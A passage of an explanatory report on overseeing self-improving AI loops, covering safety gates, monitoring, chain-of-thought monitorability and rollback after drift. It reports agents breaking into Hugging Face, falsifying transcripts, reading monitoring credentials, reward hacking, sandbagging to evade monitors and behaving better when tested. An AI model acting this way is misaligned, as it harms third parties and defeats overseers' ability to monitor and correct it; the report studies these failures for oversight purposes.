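| 4 | 2.3% | 819 | 226,000 |

A separation of 1 describes a rather poor gate, but real gates can be worse. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports separations below 0.1 for gates tested on simulated robots. These gates checked the numbers inside the robots' controllers. A gate that runs the changed agent and tests its behaviour might do much better.

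Scrivens also tested 18 classifiers on a small controller with 240 parameters, and none met both demands. One fixed gate accepted 37% of unsafe changes and only 42% of safe ones. Another, which retrained during the run, rejected everything after step 42. But any gate with a constant error rate fails the first demand by definition, so the 18 failures support the theory less than they may seem to.

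Both papers are preprints by a single author. The main theorem assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe proposals stay the same throughout the run, which is unlikely when the agent making the proposals keeps changing. Scrivens says that the finite result avoids this assumption, but the formula still uses a single value for the separation throughout the run. If the agent learned to propose unsafe changes that looked safe, the separation would shrink and the gate would do worse than the formula predicts.

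### Gates that prove a change is safe

The bound doesn't apply to a gate that never accepts an unsafe change. A sound verifier is such a gate because it accepts a change only when it can prove the change is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so the risk doesn't build up however many changes the loop proposes.

Scrivens gives an example in which the agent starts from a version known to be safe by a margin $m$. If moving the agent's parameters by a distance $d$ can reduce the margin by at most $Ld$, then every version less than $m/L$ away is also safe, and the gate only has to measure the distance. When the agent nears the edge of this region, it needs a full safety check before the gate can draw a new region around it.

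The difference between this gate and a classifier is less fundamental than Scrivens suggests, because the distance rule also sorts changes into two groups. The bound doesn't apply to it because the region contains no unsafe changes, so the overlap assumption is false there. However, the agent can take only small steps. On the 240-parameter controller, the verifier accepted all 500 changes when they were about 30 times smaller than those Scrivens used for the first classifiers. At the original size, it accepted almost none.

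Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the level reached after a short round of training. All 50 versions tested inside the region were safe by this standard, and Scrivens put the gate's true positive rate at 35%.

However, Scrivens estimated $L$ from measurements and didn't prove it was large enough. Even with a fivefold safety factor in the estimate, the radius $m/L$ came to about 97, and Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Of 100 versions tested outside the capped region, eight were unsafe, all more than 1.5 times the capped radius away. If any of those eight lay within a distance of 97, the estimate of $L$ was too low, and the uncapped gate would have accepted an unsafe model.

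Perplexity is also a poor measure of alignment with human intent. A model could start helping people write malware and still predict ordinary text as well as before.

Scrivens ran a more relevant safety check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. With ten prompts, the gate required 42 full checks in 200 training steps, and the model passed them all. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks and ended with a safety score of 0.98, which Scrivens counts as unsafe. The gate can greatly reduce the number of full checks, but it can't make up for a check that is too easy. In a separate experiment with a simulated robot arm, the gate let through six unsafe changes in 400 decisions in one of five runs, although a sound gate should let through none.

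To protect human intent, a verifier would need a precise statement of what people want, and nobody has one. It can still enforce the rules people write, but its guarantee covers only those rules. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that safe machine learning is logically impossible because people can't list every safety rule, but this doesn't follow, since a verifier can work from an incomplete list.

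*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a similar limit for improvements in general. If proposed changes can refer to themselves, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Limiting the gate to a bounded test makes a guarantee possible, but only for the test score, which can rise every round while the agent's true performance falls.

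### Reusing the same test

Most working loops use a simpler gate that keeps a change if it raises the test score. According to *PACE* (2026), current loops don't allow for chance when they do this. If 100 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, the gate will keep about five of them.

Reusing a test creates another problem, because each decision reveals a little about the test and the agent can adapt to it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the agent only whether the gate accepted its change, not the score. The method then divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

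A simplified calculation gives a rough estimate of how many outside test questions a loop needs. By a standard bound, about 600 are enough to be 95% sure that a fixed agent's measured accuracy is no more than 5 percentage points too high. After 20 yes-or-no decisions there are $2^{20}$ possible histories, or about a million, and each could have led to a different agent. Getting the same assurance for all of them at once takes about 3,400 questions. Each further decision adds about 140, so the people running the loop can work out in advance how many they will need.

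*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also corrects for reused test data, and tolerates a small loss in performance so that the gate misses fewer real improvements. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines similar methods for an unlimited series of changes, but doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the agent itself proposes the changes. All of these methods control errors in measuring the score, but they can't show whether the score measures what people want.

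### What each kind of outside input can catch

Wang and colleagues propose several ways to bring outside information into a loop, including fixed rules, periodic human review and real-world data, but they don't test them. These inputs and an external model such as ANCHOR's reviewer each have different blind spots:

| Outside input | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Known faults that a program can recognise, such as banned commands | New faults and harm that depends on context |
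| Fresh human data | Gaps in what the agent has practised, and new wishes that appear in the data | Faults in areas the data doesn't cover |
| Periodic human review | Unfamiliar faults, and goals that people expressed badly | Rare faults outside the sample, and work too difficult for the reviewers to judge |
| External model | Recurring faults across more work than people could read | Faults it shares with the agent, and changes in people's wishes since its own training |

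Fixed rules take little enough compute to run on every output. They could stop an agent from using a forbidden command, but they often wouldn't be enough to determine whether a user wanted the agent to use a permitted one. An external model can make some of these judgements, but the oversight then depends on how reliable that model is.

Only new input from people can show that their wishes have changed. A small amount may help a lot. Shi and colleagues cite R-Few, a method in which limited outside guidance stabilised a self-training loop. But the input has to concern the behaviour at risk.

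The number of outputs people need to check depends on how rare a fault is, and hardly at all on how many outputs the loop produces. If 1% of outputs contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the loop produced ten thousand outputs or ten million. If only 0.1% contain it, reviewers need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault when they see it.

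How often reviewers should check outputs depends on how quickly a fault can spread. The unsafe shortcut in the earlier example spreads slowly, growing from 1% of outputs to about 2.5% in ten cycles. Checking 300 outputs every ten cycles would almost certainly reveal it long before it overtook the safe behaviour.

Some changes happen much faster. Shao and colleagues' refund simulation was stable for 60 rounds before a sudden decline, so a schedule based on those rounds would have made reviews far too infrequent. Automatic checks that take little compute could run in every cycle and alert people sooner, provided they can detect the fault.

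## How can the loop be monitored?

People can monitor a loop by checking the tasks it sets, its actions, its reasoning, its scores, and the behaviour of each new version. They also have to recognise what an alert means. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's security tools had raised an alert about the same kind of test, but staff let the testing continue.

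### How OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

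The technical report from OpenAI shows that people had several chances to notice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and added safeguards, and testing resumed on 7 July |
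| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and made the connection |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

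At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning focused on internal coding work, not research tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment in hindsight. Staff had already misjudged earlier alerts, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, so another alert would have helped only if someone had understood its importance.

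A simple count of incidents could also have misled them. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

Reading the records afterwards was expensive. Wijk and two colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in AI model credits, partly on experiments. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. Investigators can do this after a serious incident, but they could hardly do it after every cycle of a loop.

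People had set the test, so this was not a self-sustaining loop. But OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to earlier training in which automatic scoring had rewarded similar shortcuts, and a self-sustaining loop would also train on automatic scores.

### What to watch at each stage

Each stage of a cycle offers something to measure, and each measure has gaps:

| Stage | Usable measure | What it can miss |
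|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Share of tasks of each kind, and share that no version can solve | Harm from training on innocent-looking tasks |
| Actions and effects | Departures from normal runs, such as new network connections or permissions | Harm that looks like normal work, and effects that nobody records |
| Reasoning | Share of reasoning texts that a separate model flags for cheating or deception | Reasoning that the agent leaves out or disguises |
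| Rewards | Gap between the loop's scores and outside scores for the same attempts | Mistakes that both scorers make |
| Changed version | Results on fixed tests, compared with earlier versions | Untested behaviour, and agents that recognise a test |

Unsolved tasks are easy to count and can give early warning. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This matters for a loop like Absolute Zero, whose reward favours very hard tasks. However, checking the tasks isn't enough, since models became less safe even after training on Absolute Zero's harmless puzzles.

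Rewards can hide cheating because an attempt that cheats can score as well as an honest one. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the agent was capable. Checking a random sample of high-scoring attempts might have revealed the copying.

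An agent that sets its own tasks can also appear to improve by choosing easier ones. *Which* tasks a comparison uses therefore matters, as *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains for agents whose users bring them different tasks as they change. Let $V(A,t)$ be the expected reward of agent $A$ on task $t$, and let $\mathcal{D}_A$ be the tasks that this agent faces. In simplified notation, the change from $A$ to a new version $A'$ is

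$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}_A}\big[V(A',t)-V(A,t)\big]$$

if both versions do the old version's tasks, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}_{A'}}\big[V(A',t)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{D}_A}\big[V(A,t)\big]$$

if each does its own. Suppose the old version scores 60% on its own tasks, while the new one scores 75% on its own tasks but only 55% on the old ones. The loop's reward has risen by 15 points, although the new version is 5 points worse at the old tasks.

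A changed version of an agent is easier to inspect if the agent learns by writing notes to itself. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that people can read such notes to see what the agent has learned, and reports cases of reward hacking during learning. Changes to a neural network's weights are much harder to interpret. But a rule in the notes may look sensible and cause harm only when the agent applies it to a different task, as in SEABench.

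### Why the monitor must be out of the agent's reach

An agent that improves its own work doesn't necessarily get better at noticing its failures. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had coding agents write and improve programs that then ran without them. The agents also wrote checks to run inside the programs. The researchers changed the programs' environments and counted a failure whenever a program lost more than half its original performance. The table shows the share of failures each kind of check missed in programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

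| Setting | Failures | Program's own checks | Outside rule based on results | General outside monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Managing a simulated online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld, compiling daily reports | 28 | 89% | – | 61% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The outside rule raised an alarm when the program's success count fell below half its usual level. The general monitor learned from 20 normal runs what each program's records usually looked like. It caught most failures in the first three settings, but in those settings it also raised an alarm in 52–69% of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. In Craftax it was useless because it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed. Some of the estimates are very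 uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the programs' own checks in Kangaroo runs from 13% to 91%.

The loop kept a new program only if it did the task better, so agents weren't rewarded for writing reliable checks. When the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back, the share of failures those checks missed in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models still missed 84–100% of failures. A capable agent can therefore write good checks on its own work if it has a reason to.

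These agents had no reason to hide their failures, but an agent trying to cheat does. The ExploitGym agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors used a different record from the transcripts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with its own monitoring.

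The agent should have no permission to change the monitor, its records, or the rules for raising an alarm. But these restrictions don't guarantee that the monitor's judgement will be independent. A copy of the agent on a locked server would be safe from tampering but would probably make many of the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues rank a model's unaided self-assessment as the weakest kind of evaluation and formal verifiers as the strongest.

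### How much people would have to read

People need to review about 3,000 randomly chosen actions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 actions. A fast loop can take far more actions than that before they finish. Suppose a loop takes 10,000 actions per cycle and completes a cycle every hour, while a team reviews 200 actions a day. The team would need 15 days to review 3,000 actions. By then the loop would have completed 360 cycles and taken 3.6 million actions, about 3,600 of which would show the behaviour.

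The number of cases that occur before people find one depends only on the fraction of actions they review. If that fraction is $f$, the chance that they miss all of the first $m$ cases is $(1-f)^m$, which falls to 5% when

$$m\approx\frac{3}{f}.$$

Here the team reviews one action in 1,200, so $m$ is again about 3,600. A rarer behaviour would take longer to reach this number, and one that was spreading would reach it sooner. If the loop ran ten times as fast with the same reviewers, about 36,000 cases could occur before they found one. That many cases may be acceptable for clumsy wording, but not for break-ins.

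An automatic monitor can make up for poor judgement by reading everything. If it recognises only one in ten cases of misbehaviour, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of the first 29. But this assumes that its chance of recognising each case is independent of the others. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour at all, it will miss every case, while people reading a random sample would eventually find one.

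Over five months, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is few enough for people to read. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, but this doesn't show how many problems the monitor and employees both missed.

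People could estimate how often the monitor misses problems by reading a random sample of the sessions it hadn't flagged. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged sessions had a problem they would recognise. Among ten million unflagged sessions, almost 10,000 could still have such a problem.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal an agent's plan to cheat before the agent carries it out. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring the chain of thought offers an unusual but fragile opportunity for AI safety.

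One argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning is based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and results from a later layer can return to earlier layers only through a token the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, where models tend to use ordinary language because they learned from human writing. On easier tasks, a model may not need to write out its reasoning but often does so anyway. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their tests.

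A suspicious chain of thought is much stronger evidence of a problem than a clean one is of safety, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down and may write down only the harmless part. Korbak and colleagues also warn that training could make the text less readable. This risk is especially relevant to self-sustaining loops because they add no new human writing that might keep the model's language close to ours.

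OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. Longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. A small model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests the less demanding approach of checking whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text covers the steps that lead to the answer. OpenAI has released many of its tests, which the people running a loop could use on each new version.

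OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast gives Astra's controllability score as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI had earlier called the lack of such control reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

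When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went unnoticed. OpenAI says that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and it thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decline. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most output lengths, according to OpenAI's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

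In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the monitor relied on the chain of thought, it may also have raised fewer flags because Astra's chain of thought revealed less.

Future designs could make monitoring even harder. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through some layers repeatedly, so it can reason more before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI says it wants to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, but it also says its results show the need for other ways to check alignment.

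### When a monitor's verdict becomes a reward

If developers lower an agent's reward whenever a monitor flags cheating, they may no longer be able to use that monitor to tell whether the training worked. Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor flags 90 of them. After the agent is trained against the flags, the monitor flags none. The agent may have stopped cheating on those 90 tasks, leaving the ten that the monitor never caught, or it may have learned to disguise the cheating and still cheat on all 100. The monitor would flag none in either case.

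Repeatedly discarding flagged versions has a similar but weaker effect, because it favours versions whose faults the monitor can't detect. Korbak and colleagues warn that even using a monitor to find and fix loopholes in training tasks could put some pressure on the chain of thought over many training runs.

As a precaution, developers can hide the chain of thought from the programs that award scores. OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but in May 2026 it announced that some graders had accidentally scored chains of thought. According to the announcement, which CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces, OpenAI fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that its models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's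 analysis. However, limited accidental grading is weak evidence of what would happen in a loop that graded chains of thought in every cycle.

Some self-rewards put pressure on the reasoning by design. Intuitor's confidence score covers the reasoning as well as the answer, so it rewards reasoning that sounds certain. A vote on final answers puts less direct pressure on the reasoning because it scores only the answer.

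At least one monitor should therefore have no influence on rewards or on which versions are kept. *AgentEvolver* (2026) applies the same principle to task performance by separating the comparisons used during development from a later independent assessment. People can still investigate what the separate monitor finds, but if they tune the loop until that monitor's alarms stop, they will need another monitor to know whether the problem is gone.

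### Agents that recognise a test

Models sometimes detect that people are testing them, and this can change how they behave. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of its ordinary tasks, but detects 90% of tests and always follows the rule in those. Testers would measure a rate of 1%, and running more tests would make them more confident in that figure without correcting it.

An agent's beliefs about a test can affect its behavior even when they are false. Many ExploitGym agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up this check. The belief didn't stop the agents from cheating, but it led them to put a lot of work into falsifying their transcripts to try to hide it.

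An agent's chain of thought may reveal that it suspects it is being tested, in which case people should give the result less weight. But if the agent can control what it writes, the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test.

Random samples of the loop's ordinary work largely avoid this problem if people choose them afterwards, because the agent can't know which actions they will review. Such samples can't show how the agent would behave in a dangerous situation that hasn't come up, so people still need tests for those situations. They can also build some tests from ordinary tasks and compare how often the agent breaks the rules in those tests and in its ordinary work. If it does so in 1% of the tests and 10% of similar ordinary tasks, its good results on tests of dangerous situations deserve much less trust.

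## How can a loop that has drifted be corrected?

Once a fault in a loop is detected, a person or program must still produce a version without the fault, put that version into use, and choose which version the loop will improve next. A loop can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the steps separately in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. In many of their runs, an unsafe program stayed in use for dozens of rounds while a correct one sat in storage.

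### A shortcut that stopped being safe

Zhang and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that carry out protected actions: returning private data, writing files inside a permitted folder, using a tool that needs approval, and acting with a simulated user's consent. Each test mixes requests with changes, such as the loss of a permission. The test environment keeps its own record of what each program does, so leaving an action out of the output doesn't hide it. A program must also carry out every permitted request, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

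The editing model usually has to make the program use fewer resources without breaking any rule. For example, a program might request permission from a service before every action, using 12 units each time. It could instead use one unit to check whether the user's permission record has changed since the last request. The editing model rewrites the program to store the last answer and request permission again only when the record changes, and the new version passes every test.

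Then the service starts letting people share their access. Suppose a manager shares her access with an assistant and later loses it. The assistant should lose access too, but the assistant's own record hasn't changed, so the program keeps using the saved answer. The original program still gets this right because it checks access every time.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 programs through four rounds of editing, then introduced either this rule or a similar one about classified resources. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs all still worked. The unsafe ones were also easy to repair. When the loop kept editing its current program and ran only versions that passed the new tests, every program was safe one round later.

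### Old scores can keep a bad program running

Some loops store many versions in an archive and choose among them by score. Zhang and colleagues tested this design in 48 longer runs, using parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new rule was added after round 8. When the loop chose by the scores it had already stored, it kept the same unsafe programs until round 100 in 22 runs, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct alternative.

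In one run, a program from round 3 had a stored score of 0.108. The loop chose it every time, even though it would have scored zero under the new tests and the archive already held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. Refreshing the scores made the loop switch to the round-13 program before the editor had written anything new.

After 60 rounds with refreshed scores, all 48 programs were fully correct on the original tests. Three were unsafe on a separate set of tests that combined events in ways that had not appeared in the loop, compared with 25 when the loop used old scores. One of the three stored a separate decision for each request but kept a single version number for all requests. Rechecking request A updated that number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current.

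Faults could also return. On the separate tests, one program was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93, each time because of new code. Testing is therefore still needed after a successful correction.

Zhang and colleagues also varied where the loop applied the new tests. Testing only the program that the editor would work on next left 22 of 72 programs unsafe. Testing the program that would run left none unsafe on the original tests, even when the editor had started from an unsafe one. If a loop can do only one of these checks, it should test the program that will run.

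### When every candidate fails

A gate that rejects every failing proposal can still leave a failed program running. In each round of these experiments, the loop compares its current program with two proposed rewrites. Under a common rule, the program that runs after round $g$ is

$$w_g=\begin{cases}\text{the best program that passes} & \text{if any passes},\\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none passes.}\end{cases}$$

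The second line is meant as a precaution, since it makes no change without a proven improvement, but it therefore keeps $w_{g-1}$, one of the programs that have just failed.

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. In six cases for GPT and eight for Sonnet, neither of the model's two proposed repairs passed. All 14 remained unsafe when the current program was kept, but all 14 became safe when the loop returned to the original program. In a larger set of their runs, an unsafe program ran despite full testing in 346 rounds. In every one, the loop had rejected all the candidates and rerun the previous round's code. Nearly all of these rounds came from Qwen, which was worse at finding repairs.

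It is better to return a drifted loop to a stored version that passes the current tests, or to pause it if none does. Returning to the last version that passed the old tests is not enough, because 20 of 72 such versions were unsafe after the rule change and another 15 made other mistakes.

Sometimes no stored version meets the requirements. In 24 runs, Zhang and colleagues added a requirement that even the original program didn't meet. Pausing the agent prevented unauthorised actions until the editor found a repair, which took one round in 23 runs and two in the other. Pausing suits an agent that reads files on request, but it could do harm if the agent were running a hospital's ventilation. An agent in that role needs a simple backup that people have already tested.

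### Which version to repair, and what repair costs

An editor can work from the original program instead of the version in use. Zhang and colleagues gave three weaker editors six rounds to repair 42 failed programs that those editors had produced. 14 programs were still unsafe at the end when the editors worked on the failed versions, compared with only one when they started again from the original. This is probably because the failed program contains the faulty shortcut, and a weak editor patches around it.

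The choice of starting point mattered much less for stronger editors. GPT repaired all 42 programs either way, and Sonnet left one unsafe when it edited the failed version. GPT's repairs still took time, and when it edited the failed versions, an incorrect program was in use in 7 of 252 rounds. Running the original program while GPT worked on the repair reduced this to zero.

An operator could avoid all these failures by never changing the original program, at the price of every improvement. To see how much improvement is compatible with safety, Zhang and colleagues followed 288 initially correct programs for 12 rounds under unchanged rules:

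| Method | Fully correct at the end | Average running cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, full tests from round 4 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original program, full tests from round 4 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |
| Return to a version that passes current tests | 288 | 43.5% |

Part of the larger saving in the first row came from skipping checks the rules required. In the consent tasks, 60 of the 61 switches from a safe program to an unsafe one also cut the running cost, so a loop that rewards lower cost will reward such shortcuts.

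The savings don't include the cost of testing. If each version handles only one batch of work, testing costs more than the better programs save. With 100 batches per version, the last method's total cost is about 35% lower than the original program's.

### How far these results carry over

These experiments had a correct starting program, an exact statement of what was allowed, and an editor that never changed. Most self-sustaining loops lack all three. The smaller base model behind Absolute Zero was not very safe even before self-training, so returning to it would restore only that level of safety. A program can check whether an agent had permission to open a file, but not whether a user would have wanted the file opened. When an agent edits itself, drift can make it a worse editor, so the people correcting it may need to restore the editor as well.

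The new rule also came from outside the loop, from Zhang and colleagues, who announced it and supplied tests for it at the same time. In a closed loop, nobody would announce the rule or supply the tests. An agent using the remembered permission would see its actions succeed with less effort than before, and its scores would give it no reason to change. It could discover the new rule by itself only if the service blocked the action or reported an error.

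*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, but the definition allows separate verifiers. A verifier connected to the service's permission system could pass on a new rule automatically. People would still have to keep that system up to date, and each update would add new information about their wishes to the loop. The loop would no longer be isolated, but maintaining the rules would take people far less work than marking the agent's answers.

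The evidence outside permission checks is limited. Zhang and colleagues tried the same methods on customer service agents for simulated airlines and shops. With rollback, the number of successful tasks fell from 176 to 167 out of 320, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Unauthorised actions did not clearly become more frequent as the agents evolved, so there was little drift to correct in these runs.

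### Restoring a model's weights

After a neural network has drifted, people can load an earlier checkpoint or retrain the current model. Loading a checkpoint restores the old weights exactly but discards everything the model has learned since.

It is hard to know which earlier checkpoint to restore. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, most of the fall in refusals came in the first 200 of 500 steps, so a checkpoint from step 300 would already have lost much of its safety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. There, the bad behavior usually appeared late, only after the model had learned at least 75% of its task. With two large open models, choosing an earlier checkpoint avoided the problem completely in five of seven cases.

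Since the timing varies this much, people have to run safety tests on the saved versions and keep enough of them. In the previous section's example, the loop completed 360 cycles before reviewers could be reasonably sure of finding a rare fault. If it had saved only its last 100 versions, there might be no clean version left.

Retraining keeps the model's new skills, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed. Shao and colleagues' safety training after Absolute Zero recovered only part of a small loss in safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports much better results for Llama and Qwen models that had become unsafe after training on harmless data. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 harmless ones, and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000. For one Llama model, adding a fixed prefix without retraining cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 85.7% to 34.9%. The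 harmless training had apparently made the model less likely to refuse without removing its ability to do so.

This may explain the difference. The model that Shao and colleagues repaired had started from a base model with fairly weak safety behaviour, so retraining had less to restore. But only their experiment involved a self-training loop, and it tested one model.

A retrained model can also look more fully repaired than it is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that returned to normal on its main test after 35 steps of training on correct data, while some other measures took much longer to recover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave them about ten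 times as often when asked to format its answers as Python text.

That was still only 0.41% of answers, so the retraining had removed most of the problem. The results were worse when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python format. A loop that adds a few good examples to its own faulty data resembles this mixed case. After repairing a loop like Absolute Zero, testers should put some of their questions in the form of programming tasks, because ordinary conversation might not reveal the fault.

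*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) found that correcting harmful examples before training reduced misalignment more than deleting them. For models that were already misaligned, a short period of training on corrected answers worked better than the same amount of ordinary training. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the questions that had caused the harm. This would help the operators of a loop, who may never find every bad example among millions, but they would still need a source of correct answers that doesn't share the loop's fault.

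### What a checkpoint leaves behind

Restoring the weights has no effect on an agent that stores what it learns elsewhere. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tested two designs, and both kept the model fixed and stored everything the agent learned in an external memory.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Practice Makes Unsafe* how harm can survive in such a store. Between an agent's tasks, they cleared everything except its library of saved skills. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to a team server, and to save it as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent writes a script that sends the private settings to an outside address. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

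All 21 combinations of agent and learning method that Mao and colleagues tested saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. Nine of the 21 tasks in each run were malicious, so the experiment supports the claim that unsafe skills persist more strongly than the claim that ordinary use would produce them. Their remedy uses one model to look for unsafe steps in each new skill and another to remove them, and it retires skills that later lead to harm. In tests with one of the agents, it reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. A more cautious variant keeps more of each skill's useful steps and can quarantine a doubtful skill and restore it later. This variant reduced harm by 16 percentage points and lowered the success rate on ordinary work by at most 1.3 points.

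Changes to an agent's tools and settings may be hard to undo because a change can erase the information needed to reverse it. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, its new settings contain only the 60, so undoing the change requires an earlier record of the 30. If the agent added a limit where there was none, the record must show that no limit was set.

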